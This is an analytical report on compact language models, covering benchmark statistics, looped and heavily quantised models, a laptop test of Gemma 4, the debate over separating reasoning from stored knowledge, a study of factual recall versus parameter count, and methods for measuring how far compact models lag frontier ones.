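*DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), a test of long software engineering jobs, has 113 tasks. For a model that passes 48% of them, the margin of error is about plus or minus nine percentage points. With 51 tasks, it would be about 14. Running the same tasks again reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers, but only adding new tasks reduces the error from the choice of tasks. When two models are tested on the same tasks, comparing their results task by task is more precise than comparing their totals.

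Some testers set the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next token. A rerun then gives the same answer, so testers learn more by rewording the questions or using normal settings, under which answers vary.

Tests should include long tasks as well as short ones because small error rates compound. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake would score 98% on a test of single steps, but it would complete only 82% of ten-step tasks and 36% of 50-step tasks. Real systems can sometimes notice and repair their errors, so this calculation may be too pessimistic.

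Tests should also record the time taken and the number of tokens used. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that this model, which is well above the size limit for compact models, scored 18 points higher than its predecessor on the same index version. It also produced around 150,000 output tokens per task, compared with 37,000 for its predecessor. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer reasoning, which is slow on a home computer.

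Finally, a compact model should be compared with a frontier model on the same version of the same test. In August 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the model was one point behind GLM-5.2, the target in Ahmad Osman's forecast for late 2027. On that version of the index, a compact model had almost reached Osman's target more than a year early. The Qwen model now scores 20 because Artificial Analysis has changed the tests. Its two scores can't be compared, and the one-point gap in August doesn't show how far apart the two models would be on the current tests.

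A single test is also a poor basis for ranking models. When Artificial Analysis compared Inkling 2 Small with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its medium setting, Inkling scored higher on one coding test (25% to 11%) but lower on another (13% to 30%).

### Inkling 2 Mini: more computation from the same parameters

Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November 2026. It stores about 26 billion parameters, within the 40-billion limit. The build is unusually easy to identify because the developer ships the model at low precision. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) describes a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit formats for the expert weights. According to the Russian-language article *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), the weights take about 20 GB, an average of 6 bits per parameter, and the company recommends a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory.

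Inkling 2 Mini is a looped transformer, which means it runs some of its layers more than once. In an ordinary language model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, and every layer updates this list once before the model predicts the next token. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers. The first six and the last six run once, and the 12 in the middle run three times. Each token therefore goes through 6 + 36 + 6 = 48 layer passes, as many as in an ordinary 48-layer model, but the computer stores the weights of only 24 layers.

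Raschka describes looping as just reusing layers, which is simpler than some of the publicity suggests. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a much smaller model that runs its whole stack of 22 layers twice. Looping is still valuable for compact models because it adds computation without using more memory for weights, and memory is the scarcest resource on a home computer. The extra steps take place before the model outputs anything, so they add no tokens.

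Reusing weights adds work for the processor, which is why Inkling 2 Mini has several "active parameter" counts. Thinking Machines, which announced the design in *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), puts the active parameters at 3.4 billion. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) counts 3.1 billion different weights per text token, or 5.4 billion if every use of a weight is counted. The 5.4 billion figure is the best guide to computation.

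Thinking Machines also trained a research version with a variable number of passes. *20 ГБ и ноутбук* reports that going from one pass to three raised this version's time horizon on problems solved without written reasoning from 16 seconds to 37. On a test of chained logical operations, it kept improving up to ten passes, although the company had trained it with at most five. These results suggest that looping can partly substitute for the written reasoning other models use. But 37 seconds is far shorter than the horizons of several hours that frontier models reach when they can write out their reasoning and use tools.

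On the Intelligence Index, Inkling 2 Mini ties with Qwen3.8 27B at its highest reasoning setting. The comparison is fair because both scores come from the same tester and the same version of the index.

| | Inkling 2 Mini | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters | 26 billion | 27 billion |
| Active parameters, counting repeats | 5.4 billion | 27 billion |
| Index score | 20 | 20 |
| Output tokens per task | about 152,000 | about 110,000 |
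| Minutes per task | 9.0 | 38.2 |
| Cost per task | $0.59 | $3.53 |

Artificial Analysis estimates that Inkling 2 Mini needs about 2.8 times less computation than Qwen3.8 27B for this score. (Multiplying the rounded parameter and token counts in the table gives 3.6.) The saving comes entirely from using less computation per token, since Inkling 2 Mini used 38% more tokens than Qwen3.8 27B. Thinking Machines says that looping lets the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens, which could still be true if the company means fewer than the same model would need without loops.

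The times in the table are for hosted services, not laptops. Each is the number of output tokens divided by the service's speed, so it changes when the service does. The page for Qwen3.8 27B, for example, now gives 28.8 minutes instead of 38.2. Generating 152,000 tokens in nine minutes requires a speed of about 280 tokens per second. A laptop running at 50 tokens per second would take about 50 minutes per task. The costs are also based on hosted services' prices. Someone who runs the model at home pays for the computer and electricity instead.

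Thinking Machines reports better results from its own tests, with 48.2% on DeepSWE v1.1 and 46.5% on version 2.2 of the Vals Index. It says that no other open-weight model below 100 billion parameters does better on either. No one had independently confirmed these figures when the model was released. The DeepSWE result is still one of the more interesting published for a compact model, because the tasks are long and *DeepSWE v1.1* grades the finished code in a clean, separate environment. If the result is correct, a model stored in a 20 GB file can complete almost half of a demanding set of engineering tasks. The model ties with Qwen3.8 27B on the broader Vals Index, which suggests that its lead in coding doesn't extend to everything else.

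Its makers admit that the model falls behind larger systems on some difficult reasoning tasks and isn't the best choice for long conversations in which the user gives many instructions at once.

Artificial Analysis gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna a score of 28 at its highest setting, where it costs $0.15 per task. That is eight points more than Inkling 2 Mini for about a quarter of the price. Luna is not OpenAI's flagship, so the gap between Inkling 2 Mini and the frontier is presumably larger.

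### Bonsai 27B: what survives at one bit per parameter

Inkling 2 Mini needs a fairly good laptop. Bonsai 27B is PrismML's attempt to fit a model of about the same size on a phone. PrismML made two compressed versions of Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier Alibaba model. Each weight can take two values in the smaller version and three in the larger one.

PrismML then ran all three models on 15 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, tool use, instruction following, knowledge and image understanding.

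| Version | Size | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.6-27B | about 54 GB | 85.0 |
| Bonsai, three values per weight | about 5.9 GB | 80.5 |
| Bonsai, two values per weight | about 3.9 GB | 76.1 |

PrismML summarises this as keeping 95% and 90% of the original's performance. The loss looks larger when counted as errors, since the original misses 15 points out of 100 and the smallest version misses almost 24, or about 60% more. A user who has to find and correct the mistakes will notice that increase more than the 10% drop in performance.

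The losses are also uneven. The Decoder reports PrismML's finding that mathematics and coding were "virtually unaffected", while the smallest version lost the most in image understanding, instruction following and tool use. A forecast based only on mathematics and coding scores would therefore underestimate how much compression to one bit reduces general capability. An assistant that books travel or manages files has to follow instructions and use tools, often for dozens of steps in a row, and even a small drop in accuracy per step can make a long task fail.

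The compression method seems better than the usual one. A conventionally compressed build of the same Qwen model scored 72.7 at 9.4 GB, and the smallest Bonsai scored higher at less than half that size. All of these results come from PrismML, which sells the technology. Its chief executive, Babak Hassibi, has confirmed that Apple and other companies are testing the models for speed, power use and performance. Independent results would be more useful than another benchmark from PrismML, especially for tool use over many steps.

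Even if the scores are accurate, long tasks are hard to run on a phone. In PrismML's battery test, the phone generated about 672 tokens for each percentage point of charge, or roughly 67,000 for a full battery, and the chip slowed slightly after just over five minutes. Qwen3.8 27B uses about 110,000 tokens for an average task on the Intelligence Index. If Bonsai needed as many, one task would take more than one and a half full charges and, at the 11 tokens per second PrismML measured, almost three hours. Bonsai is based on an older Qwen model, though, and might use fewer tokens.

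### Three Gemma 4 models on one laptop

Companies choose which tests to publish, so ordinary users' results are a helpful check. In November 2026 the blogger Lasn ran three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a MacBook Pro with 36 GB of memory. He wrote 138 checks with fixed answers before testing any of the models, and scored the replies with a program. All three models were 4-bit builds, with files of 4.6 GB for the smallest (E4B), 7.2 GB for the 12B and 14.6 GB for the 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model. He ran each with reasoning off and then on.

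Only 87 of the checks were completed by all three models. In the table, the first number is the score without reasoning and the second is the score with reasoning.

| Job (number of checks) | E4B | 12B | 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling tools (14) | 14 → 14 | 13 → 13 | 14 → 14 |
| Extracting data from sentences (40) | 40 → 39 | 39 → 39 | 40 → 39 |
| Writing JavaScript functions (10) | 9 → 8 | 9 → 6 | 10 → 5 |
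| Adapting a C program (1) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Reading a chart and a table (17) | 12 → 16 | 17 → 17 | 15 → 17 |
| Answering from a long file (5) | 4 → 4 | 5 → 5 | 4 → 4 |
| Total (87) | 80 → 82 | 84 → 81 | 84 → 80 |

All three models wrote worse code with reasoning on. Together they got 28 of 30 functions right without it and only 19 with it. The largest model wrote ten correct functions in 51 seconds without reasoning, but only five in 14 minutes with it. The test used only ten different functions, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction was the same for every model. But on Artificial Analysis' tests, reasoning doubled the score of Qwen3.8 27B. More reasoning evidently isn't always better for a compact model, so testers should try both settings on the kind of work that matters to them.

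Reasoning did help the smallest model, E4B, with other tasks. Its score rose from 5 to 8 out of 8 on database queries, from 7 to 9 out of 12 on arithmetic and logic, and from 5 to 8 out of 13 on reading code in screenshots. Over all 138 checks, it went from 107 correct answers to 121. It still did poorly on regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text, getting 2 of 6 right without reasoning and 3 of 6 with it.

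The clearest sign of trouble with longer work is that E4B did worse in the "agent loop", where a model takes one step after another, than on single tool calls. It made all 14 single calls correctly, but passed only 3 of the 6 agent checks without reasoning and 5 with it. Six checks are too few for a reliable percentage, but testing only single calls would have missed these failures.

Many of the failures were trivial. The 12B model was asked about a software repository and looked up a different owner from the one named in the question. E4B wrote a working function but gave it a slightly wrong name. One function from the largest model contained a bug but passed all nine of its tests by accident. Automatic scoring can therefore fail working answers and pass faulty ones, so it is worth reading a sample of the answers.

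This was one person's test on one busy laptop, and most of the tasks were small programming jobs. Lasn used a temperature of zero, so the results don't show how much the answers would vary under normal settings. He also had limited memory, as any home user does. By the last 51 checks, other programs had left only 6 to 11 GB free, so he could run those checks only on E4B.

### Accuracy for each watt of power

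Battery life and heat limit what a compact model can do in practice, but most benchmarks don't measure them. To account for them, the Stanford-led study *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) proposed dividing accuracy on a set of tasks by the power the computer draws. The study tested different models and chips using real questions that people had asked AI systems.

It found that this ratio improved 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. If that period is two full years, the ratio doubled about every ten months. According to the study, conventional computing doubled its performance per watt about every 18 months between 1946 and 2009. The study also found that home chips would have to become about 1.5 times more efficient to match data-centre hardware.

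The 5.3-fold gain in intelligence per watt combines better models with better chips, so it overstates how fast the models alone improved. The measure also rewards low power as much as high accuracy. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly at 20 watts scores 3 points per watt, while one that answers 90% correctly at 300 watts scores 0.3. The first scores ten times higher but is the wrong choice for a question that only the second can answer. Intelligence per watt is useful for predicting which models will be cheap to run at home, but much less useful for predicting when a compact model will match people.

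### What compact models do reliably, unreliably and not at all

Compact models are reliable at short jobs with clear instructions. In the laptop test, the three Gemma models made 82 of 84 tool calls correctly and extracted 236 of 240 pieces of data, counting runs with and without reasoning. When asked about the day's weather in Tallinn, for which they had no suitable tool, all three answered that they had no access to live data instead of misusing another tool. With reasoning off, they wrote short functions almost as reliably. PrismML's results suggest that models keep their mathematics and coding abilities even under extreme compression, though that still needs an independent test.

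Compact models are unreliable when a task has many steps, many simultaneous instructions or details that must be exactly right. Inkling 2 Mini's developer reports that it fails slightly more than half of the DeepSWE tasks. Thinking Machines and PrismML both acknowledge weaknesses in instruction following, and the Gemma models made mistakes with regular expressions and small text in screenshots. Compact models are also weak at recalling facts without looking them up. They can still save time on such work if checking an answer is much quicker than producing it, as it often is with code that has good tests.

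Compact models can't do some things at all without outside help. A model with no internet connection can't know today's weather or the latest version of a program. Compact models also can't learn permanently from their work, though software can save notes for them to read later. Larger models have the same limitations.

No one knows whether a compact model can complete a project that takes a person several days. Most of the tests described here use much shorter tasks, and METR has hardly tested compact models. The 48.2% score on DeepSWE is a reason to test compact models on such projects soon, preferably with someone other than the developer running the test.

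## Separating reasoning ability from stored knowledge

Current compact models do short, clearly specified jobs well but recall facts poorly. How much this weakness matters for a forecast depends on whether a model can reason well without knowing much. If it can, developers could leave most facts out of a model and keep it small. If good reasoning needs a broad store of facts, the number of facts that fit in a compact model will limit how well it reasons.

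### Karpathy's "cognitive core"

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that reasoning ability can be separated from stored knowledge. He thinks pre-training, the main training run in which a model learns to predict text from the internet, does two unrelated things. The model picks up knowledge, and it also becomes intelligent, because predicting text well requires internal procedures such as working out a pattern from a few examples in the prompt.

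Karpathy wants to keep the procedures a model has learned and remove most of its knowledge. He calls the remainder the "cognitive core." It would contain ways of thinking, problem-solving strategies and the idea of an experiment, but little memory of the documents the model learned them from.

Karpathy thinks stored knowledge not only takes up space but also harms models, because they rely on what they remember and do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. A language model can recite a random string of characters after one or two passes in training, whereas people can't after reading it once. He considers this human weakness an advantage, since it forces people to look for general patterns.

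He blames poor training data for the size of today's models. A random document from a pre-training set is usually junk, such as a string of stock-ticker symbols, and a model has to be very large to absorb so much of it. "Most of that compression is memory work instead of cognitive work," he told Patel. He proposes using capable models to filter the data down to the parts that teach thinking. A much smaller model could then learn from what remains, though he expects developers would probably distil the smaller model from a much better one, so a large model would have to come first.

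Karpathy guesses that a cognitive core needs about a billion parameters. He thinks that "in 20 years", or around 2045, people will be able to have a productive conversation with a model of that size, which would detect when it lacks a fact and look it up. Patel mentions ten years in his follow-up questions, and Karpathy answers without correcting him, so the forecast is easy to misdate. Karpathy's separate forecast that useful AI agents will take about a decade isn't about small models.

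Patel thought a billion parameters was too many for the core. He pointed out that gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters, was already far better than the original GPT-4, which had more than a trillion. If models could shrink that much in a couple of years, he asked, why wouldn't the core end up at tens of millions? Karpathy gave no calculation, but said it should take "at least a billion knobs to do something interesting", then added that the number might be a little lower.

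He also conceded that the core would need some basic knowledge, because a model that had to look up everything couldn't reason internally. He therefore proposed a model with a small, well-chosen stock of facts, though how small that stock can be is still an open question.

### The objection that thinking needs knowledge

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, predicts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that the cognitive core hypothesis is wrong. He accepts that carrying unneeded facts takes computation, so developers should often want the smallest knowledge base that is sufficient. But he doubts that knowledge hinders intelligence, or that anyone can fully separate the two. He says a version of himself that was just as clever but knew far less would "effectively be kind of dumb". He thinks a billion parameters would be enough only for simple tasks on a phone.

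Mowshowitz also questions the argument about junk data. He argues that stock tickers would be easy to filter out, so if developers leave them in, the tickers are presumably useful. This is weak evidence, because developers might also keep junk when a filter would remove too much good text.

Karpathy and Mowshowitz interpret the same kind of failure differently. When Karpathy was writing nanochat, a minimal program for building a chatbot, he wrote his own version of a standard component, and AI coding assistants kept trying to put the standard one back. Karpathy thinks this shows memory getting in the way. Mowshowitz has seen similar mistakes, but he thinks the assistants' expectation was reasonable, since hardly anyone writes that component themselves. He thinks the problem is that they couldn't recognize that this case was different. A model with fewer memories might avoid the mistake, but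 so might a model that made better use of the code in front of it.

Neither Karpathy nor Mowshowitz cites an experiment. A direct test would be to train two models of the same size, one on ordinary data and one on data with most specific facts removed, then give both problems that include every fact needed to solve them. If the second model did just as well, Karpathy's view would look much stronger. If it did worse, Mowshowitz would probably be right that thinking depends on a store of knowledge.

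### How many facts a parameter can hold

Information theory measures facts in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) gives the example of the year an institution was founded. If the year could be any from 1500 to 2025, there are about 500 possibilities, and picking one takes about 9 bits. A better-designed model can't store the year in less space unless it can infer the year from something else it knows.

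Two research teams have estimated how many bits of factual knowledge a language model can store per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2025) trained models on invented facts and found a limit of about 2 bits. Invented facts are useful because the experimenter knows exactly how much information they contain, and the model can't have learned them elsewhere.

Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. They counted only memory of particular training data, not the general patterns that help a model predict any text. According to Li, they also found that models memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise. That fits Karpathy's idea that a limited memory forces a learner to look for patterns, but it doesn't show that a model with few facts reasons well.

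For a model with 1 billion parameters, the two estimates give:

- at 2 bits, 1 billion × 2 ÷ 8 = 250 million bytes, or 250 MB;
- at 3.6 bits, 1 billion × 3.6 ÷ 8 = 450 MB.

The same sum for larger models gives:

| Parameters | Facts at 2 bits each | Facts at 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 250 MB | 450 MB |
| 4 billion | 1 GB | 1.8 GB |
| 27 billion | 6.75 GB | about 12 GB |
| 40 billion | 10 GB | 18 GB |

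Mixture-of-experts models may store less knowledge per parameter. Benjamin and Lawrence, who checked Bojie Li's study in 2026, report that Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li put the figure at about 1.4 bits.

Suppose that an average fact takes 100 bits, including the link between the answer and the name it belongs to. At 2 bits per parameter, a billion parameters could then hold at most 20 million facts, which is a lot for one person to know but little compared with the internet. Lu and colleagues (2024) estimated that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a free public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. They found that capacity grows in proportion to size, so a billion parameters would hold about a thousandth of Wikidata.

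These figures are upper limits because the same parameters are also used for grammar and reasoning, and few models are trained in a way that stores knowledge efficiently.

Quantisation sets a further limit, because a file can't contain more information than it has bits. The smaller version of Bonsai 27B takes up about 3.8 GB, well below the 6.75 GB of facts that a model of its size could hold at 2 bits per parameter. If the original Qwen model held close to that many facts, compressing it this far must have erased some of them. A file that stores each parameter in 4 bits is large enough for either estimate.

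### What *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* measured

Li, who works at the start-up Pine AI, wanted to know how a model's factual knowledge depends on its size and release date. He assembled 1,400 questions whose answers a model has to remember because it can't work them out. Some came from a language model, Wikidata and records of computer science researchers, and he wrote others himself. He later excluded 89 questions as ambiguous or wrong, which left 1,311.

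Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity by testing six "landmark" models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second doesn't. Tier 7 contains the questions that none of the six could answer. Li dropped any question that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, since this usually meant the question was ambiguous.

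The table shows how three models did. A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores. Wrong answers and refusals both count as zero.

| Tier | Example | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the capital of Norway | 87% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | the composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 | the year Hunan Normal University was founded | 13% | 68% | 99% |
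| 4 | the research field of Peter Druschel | 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 5 | the year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded | 0% | 13% | 95% |
| 6 | the research field of Jeffrey Helt | 0% | 9% | 67% |
| 7 | the country where Tadekho Hill is located | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| Average | | 24% | 47% | 83% |

The best compact models correctly answer nearly all the questions in the first two tiers and at least about two-thirds of those in the third. Their accuracy drops quickly after that, while GPT-5.5 still answers 95% of tier 5 correctly.

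Li then fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models from 19 developers, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. With $N$ as the number of stored parameters in billions, the score in per cent is roughly

$$\text{score} = 24.2 + 15.9\,\log_{10} N$$

A tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points. The formula predicts 24% for a 1-billion-parameter model, 40% for 10 billion, 50% for 40 billion and 72% for a trillion. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores across the 93 models.

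The design of the test largely determines the 16-point slope, so it shouldn't be treated as a law of nature. A model that grows 2,000-fold, from the first landmark at half a billion parameters to the fifth at a trillion, should gain four of the seven tiers, or 57 points. That is about 17 points for each tenfold increase in size. Different spacing between the landmarks would have produced a different slope.

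For mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicts the score much better than active parameter count. Gemma 4 26B A4B uses only about 4 billion parameters per token but scores 45%, close to the dense 31B model's 47%. Gemma 3 4B, a dense model with about as many active parameters, scores 33%.

Training also affects the score. GLM-4.7 Flash, with 30 billion parameters, scores 54%, while Olmo 3.1 32B scores 42%. Under the formula, a gap that large would correspond to a sixfold difference in size. A developer who prioritizes factual knowledge can therefore build a model that scores much better than the average for its size.

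### Knowledge at a fixed size has barely grown

The most important result for forecasters is that newer models don't clearly know more than older ones of the same size. Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that scores, adjusted for size, rose by 0.13 points a month, or about 1.6 a year. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.33 points a month, so the trend isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. If factual knowledge followed the "densing law", the claim that capability per parameter doubles every few months, scores would have risen by about 15 points a year.

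Google's models show the same thing on a small scale. Gemma 3 27B scores 46.5%, and the newer, slightly larger Gemma 4 31B scores 47.0%.

Li found no statistically significant gain, but his data rule out only rapid progress in storing facts. They are compatible with slow progress, which could still be useful. At the top of his interval, scores would rise by about 4 points a year, and the model size needed for a given score would almost halve each year. His central estimate implies that this size shrinks by about a fifth a year. When he left out the six models with fewer than a billion parameters, the gain rose to about 0.2 points a month and came close to statistical significance.

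Tests that depend more on reasoning gave a very different result. Li collected developers' published scores for open models and adjusted them for size in the same way.

| Test | What it mostly measures | Models | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science problems | 30 | 2.0 points |
| MMLU-Pro | harder exam questions | 25 | 0.8 points |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 30 | 0.6 points |
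| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 points |

Models of a given size gained about 24 points in a year on GPQA Diamond but almost nothing on SimpleQA. Patel's example of a small model overtaking a large one fits this pattern. He called gpt-oss-20b far better than the original GPT-4, but it scores 44% on Li's questions, while GPT-4 scores 69%.

Longer reasoning doesn't make up for missing knowledge either. Li compared 30 models with and without a reasoning mode, and reasoning added 2.3 points on average. It helped most on questions of medium difficulty, where a model may have partly stored the answer, and not at all on those in tier 7.

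### What this shows about reasoning

Li explains the pattern by dividing a model's parameters into three shares, one for facts, one for skills such as reasoning, and one for language. In his account, better training makes the shares for skills and language more efficient, but the share for facts can't shrink below the facts' information content. This account is an assumption, since he didn't measure the shares, and the same parameters may well serve several purposes at once.

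His results show that small models can become much better at reasoning tests without learning many more facts, which supports part of Karpathy's argument. But all of these models kept the facts they had. Gemma 4 31B can draw on nearly all common reference knowledge and a good deal of specialist knowledge when it reasons. Its scores don't show how well it would reason with a tenth of those facts, which is what Karpathy and Mowshowitz disagree about.

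The gains on reasoning tests may also have other causes. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, and some may have trained on similar questions. Either could raise a GPQA score without making the model better at reasoning in general.

### How reliable the study is

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* is a preprint by a single author, Li, who says an AI coding agent did the planning, coding, experiments and writing under his direction. If nobody had checked it, it would deserve little confidence. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the first version and found serious problems. The code set negative tier scores to zero, although Li wrote that it did not, and they judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrong.

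Correcting both problems reduced the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li has since changed his scoring and now estimates 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Such estimates are too unstable to use for closed models.

The findings that matter for compact models held up better. Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed that scores rise with the logarithm of size, that total parameters matter more than active ones, and that knowledge at a fixed size had shown no clear improvement. They repeated the test for change over time, adjusting for developer and model family, and again without the open landmark models. The trend always stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero. They disagree with Li's claim to have "falsified" the densing law, because that law was never meant to cover the recall of obscure facts.

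Refusals could have hidden an improvement over time. Li's current scoring gives a refusal the same zero as a wrong answer, so a newer model that refuses more often can miss points on questions it could have answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the first version of the study deducted a point for each wrong answer, which favours models that refuse more often, and it also found no gain over time. Since the two scoring methods are biased in opposite directions and gave the same result, refusals probably don't explain it.

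The questions' narrow range of topics is harder to correct for. Of the 600 questions in the three hardest tiers, 259 are about computer science researchers, and many of the others are about founding dates. Benjamin and Lawrence used the same questions, so their check can't show whether the same holds for facts about law or medicine, which are closer to what a generally capable model would need at work.

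### Looking facts up instead of storing them

A small model with a search tool doesn't need to remember when Eliot, Maine, was founded. Giving a model relevant text when it is asked a question is called retrieval. This can work very well, because models use text in their prompt more accurately than text they saw in training. Karpathy compares a model's stored knowledge to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the text in its prompt to working memory. He told Patel that a model asked about a book from memory will often be roughly right, but that it does much better when given the full chapter.

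Patel estimated that Llama 3 70B, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, can store only about 0.07 bits per training token in its weights. When it reads a prompt, it keeps about 320 kilobytes per token, around 35 million times as much. A small model given the right text can therefore beat a much larger one that relies on what it learned in training. Mallen and colleagues (2023), whom Li cites, found that retrieval succeeds on less popular facts that a model fails to recall on its own.

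Retrieval uses scarce memory, though, because every page the model reads takes up space in its cache. A compact model therefore can't read everything that might be relevant.

Suppose someone takes felodipine, a drug for high blood pressure, and first asks a small model with web search what the usual starting dose is. The question makes a good search query, and the answer is a single number on a reliable page. The model needs to know almost nothing about medicine, so retrieval is enough.

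The person then says that they have felt dizzy for a week and that the only change is a healthier breakfast. A search for "felodipine dizziness" will show that dizziness is a common side effect, and the model might stop there. But grapefruit can raise the level of felodipine in the blood, so the model should ask what they now have for breakfast. A model with stored knowledge that some foods interact with drugs will ask this. A model without that knowledge might still find the grapefruit warning by reading the whole patient leaflet, but this would take more time and memory, and the model would still have to identify breakfast as relevant.

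Finally, suppose one page has a misplaced decimal point and gives the starting dose as 50 milligrams instead of 5. A model with stored knowledge of the approximate normal dose will detect the error. Without that knowledge, a model could compare several pages, but it would first need a reason to check, and the comparison fails if the pages all repeat the same mistake.

Mistakes like this are common enough to matter. When Li checked obscure Wikidata entries against other sources, founding years were right about 95% of the time, but company headquarters were right only about 25% of the time, mostly because the companies had moved. Wikidata also credited Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* to Susse Frères, the foundry that cast it in bronze. Even a model with excellent logic would have no basis for catching that error without some knowledge of art, such as who Giacometti was or that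 sculptors often use foundries.

A model must also recognise when to search. Li's data suggest that this depends more on training than on size. On tier 5 questions, Ministral 3B answered wrongly 80% of the time, while Llama 3.2 3B did so only 3% of the time and nearly always declined to answer. Some of the questions invited the model to say if it didn't know, which may have made declining easier. Llama 3.2 3B was less careful with the slightly better-known facts in tier 4, where it was right 7% of the time and wrong 22%. A small model may therefore search readily for unfamiliar facts but fail to check those it partly remembers.

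Fair experiments would give a small model and a large one the same search tool and the same limit on how much they can read. They would include questions whose wording doesn't suggest the right search, and pages with planted errors. If the small model matched the large one on simple lookups but did worse on those harder cases, the gap would show how much the large model's extra stored knowledge helped.

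A model may need fairly few facts to search well. On tier 2 of Li's test, which represents common reference knowledge, Llama 3.2 1B scores 60% and Llama 3.1 8B scores 96%. If half of a model's billion parameters stored facts, at 2 bits per parameter and 100 bits per fact, the model could hold about 10 million facts. That may be enough for basic knowledge of most fields, so the storage limit alone doesn't rule out Karpathy's billion-parameter core. Developers would still have to choose the right 10 million facts and train the model to store those rather than others.

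## Measuring how far compact models lag the frontier

Even a compact model that can look up missing facts may reach each level of performance long after the best models do. Forecasters who expect a large model to become generally capable first must add this delay, called the lag, to the date they predict for the large model to get a date for compact ones.

### The threshold method

The simplest way to measure a lag is to pick a score and compare two dates:

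1. Choose a test and a score on it.
2. Find the release date of the first frontier model to reach that score.
3. Find the release date of the first compact model to reach it.
4. Subtract the first date from the second.
5. Repeat for many scores, and preferably on several tests.

Epoch AI's table of scores up to August 2025 provides an example. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came out on 5 December 2024 and scored 52 on the version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index then in use. The first compact model in the table to reach 52 was Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, which stores about 31 billion parameters and scored 53. It came out on 29 July 2025, 236 days after o1, so the lag at this score was just under eight months.

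If the chosen score is 53 instead, o1 falls one point short, and the first frontier model to qualify is o3-mini, which scored 55 on 30 January 2025. That puts the same Qwen model only 5.9 months behind. A one-point difference changes the lag by almost two months because scores rise in jumps as new models are released, and the lag depends on where the chosen score falls within a jump. Averaging over many scores reduces this problem.

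| Index score | First frontier model | First compact model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Gemma 2 27B, June 2024 | 3.8 |
| 25 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Qwen2.5 32B, September 2024 | 4.2 |
| 30 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview, November 2024 | 6.5 |
| 40 | o1-mini, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1 (Qwen 32B), January 2025 | 4.3 |
| 45 | o1, December 2024 | QwQ-32B, March 2025 | 3.0 |
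| 50 | o1, December 2024 | EXAONE 4.0 32B, July 2025 | 7.3 |
| 55 | o3-mini, January 2025 | none by mid-August 2025 | more than 6 |

The six completed lags average just under five months. A score of 35 would give the same two models as a score of 40, so including both would count that pair twice.

The measured lag also depends on the size limit. This table allows 40 billion parameters throughout, but the RTX 5090, the graphics card that can hold a model that large, only went on sale in early 2025. Epoch AI set a limit of 28 billion for the period of the previous card. Under that limit, Qwen2.5 32B would not have counted in September 2024, and the first compact model to reach 25 would have been Microsoft's Phi 4 that December. The lag at that score would rise from 4.2 months to seven. Either rule is defensible, but a forecaster has to use the same one for the past and the future.

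The choice of test can matter even more. When Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 overtook o1 on the index, no compact model in the table had yet matched o1 on GPQA Diamond (74% for the best compact model, 75% for o1) or MMLU-Pro (82% and 84%). The index included both exams, so the Qwen model must have made up the difference on other tests.

The lag is much longer for obscure facts. On Bojie Li's knowledge questions, GLM-4.7 Flash, one of the better compact models, scores 15 points below GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, so compact models seem to be more than three years behind on this kind of recall.

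### Looking backward and looking forward

The 7.8-month gap between o1 and the Qwen model is the backward-looking lag for July 2025, which is how long before then a frontier model had been as good as the best compact one. It is also the forward-looking lag for December 2024, which is how long compact models would take to match the new frontier model.

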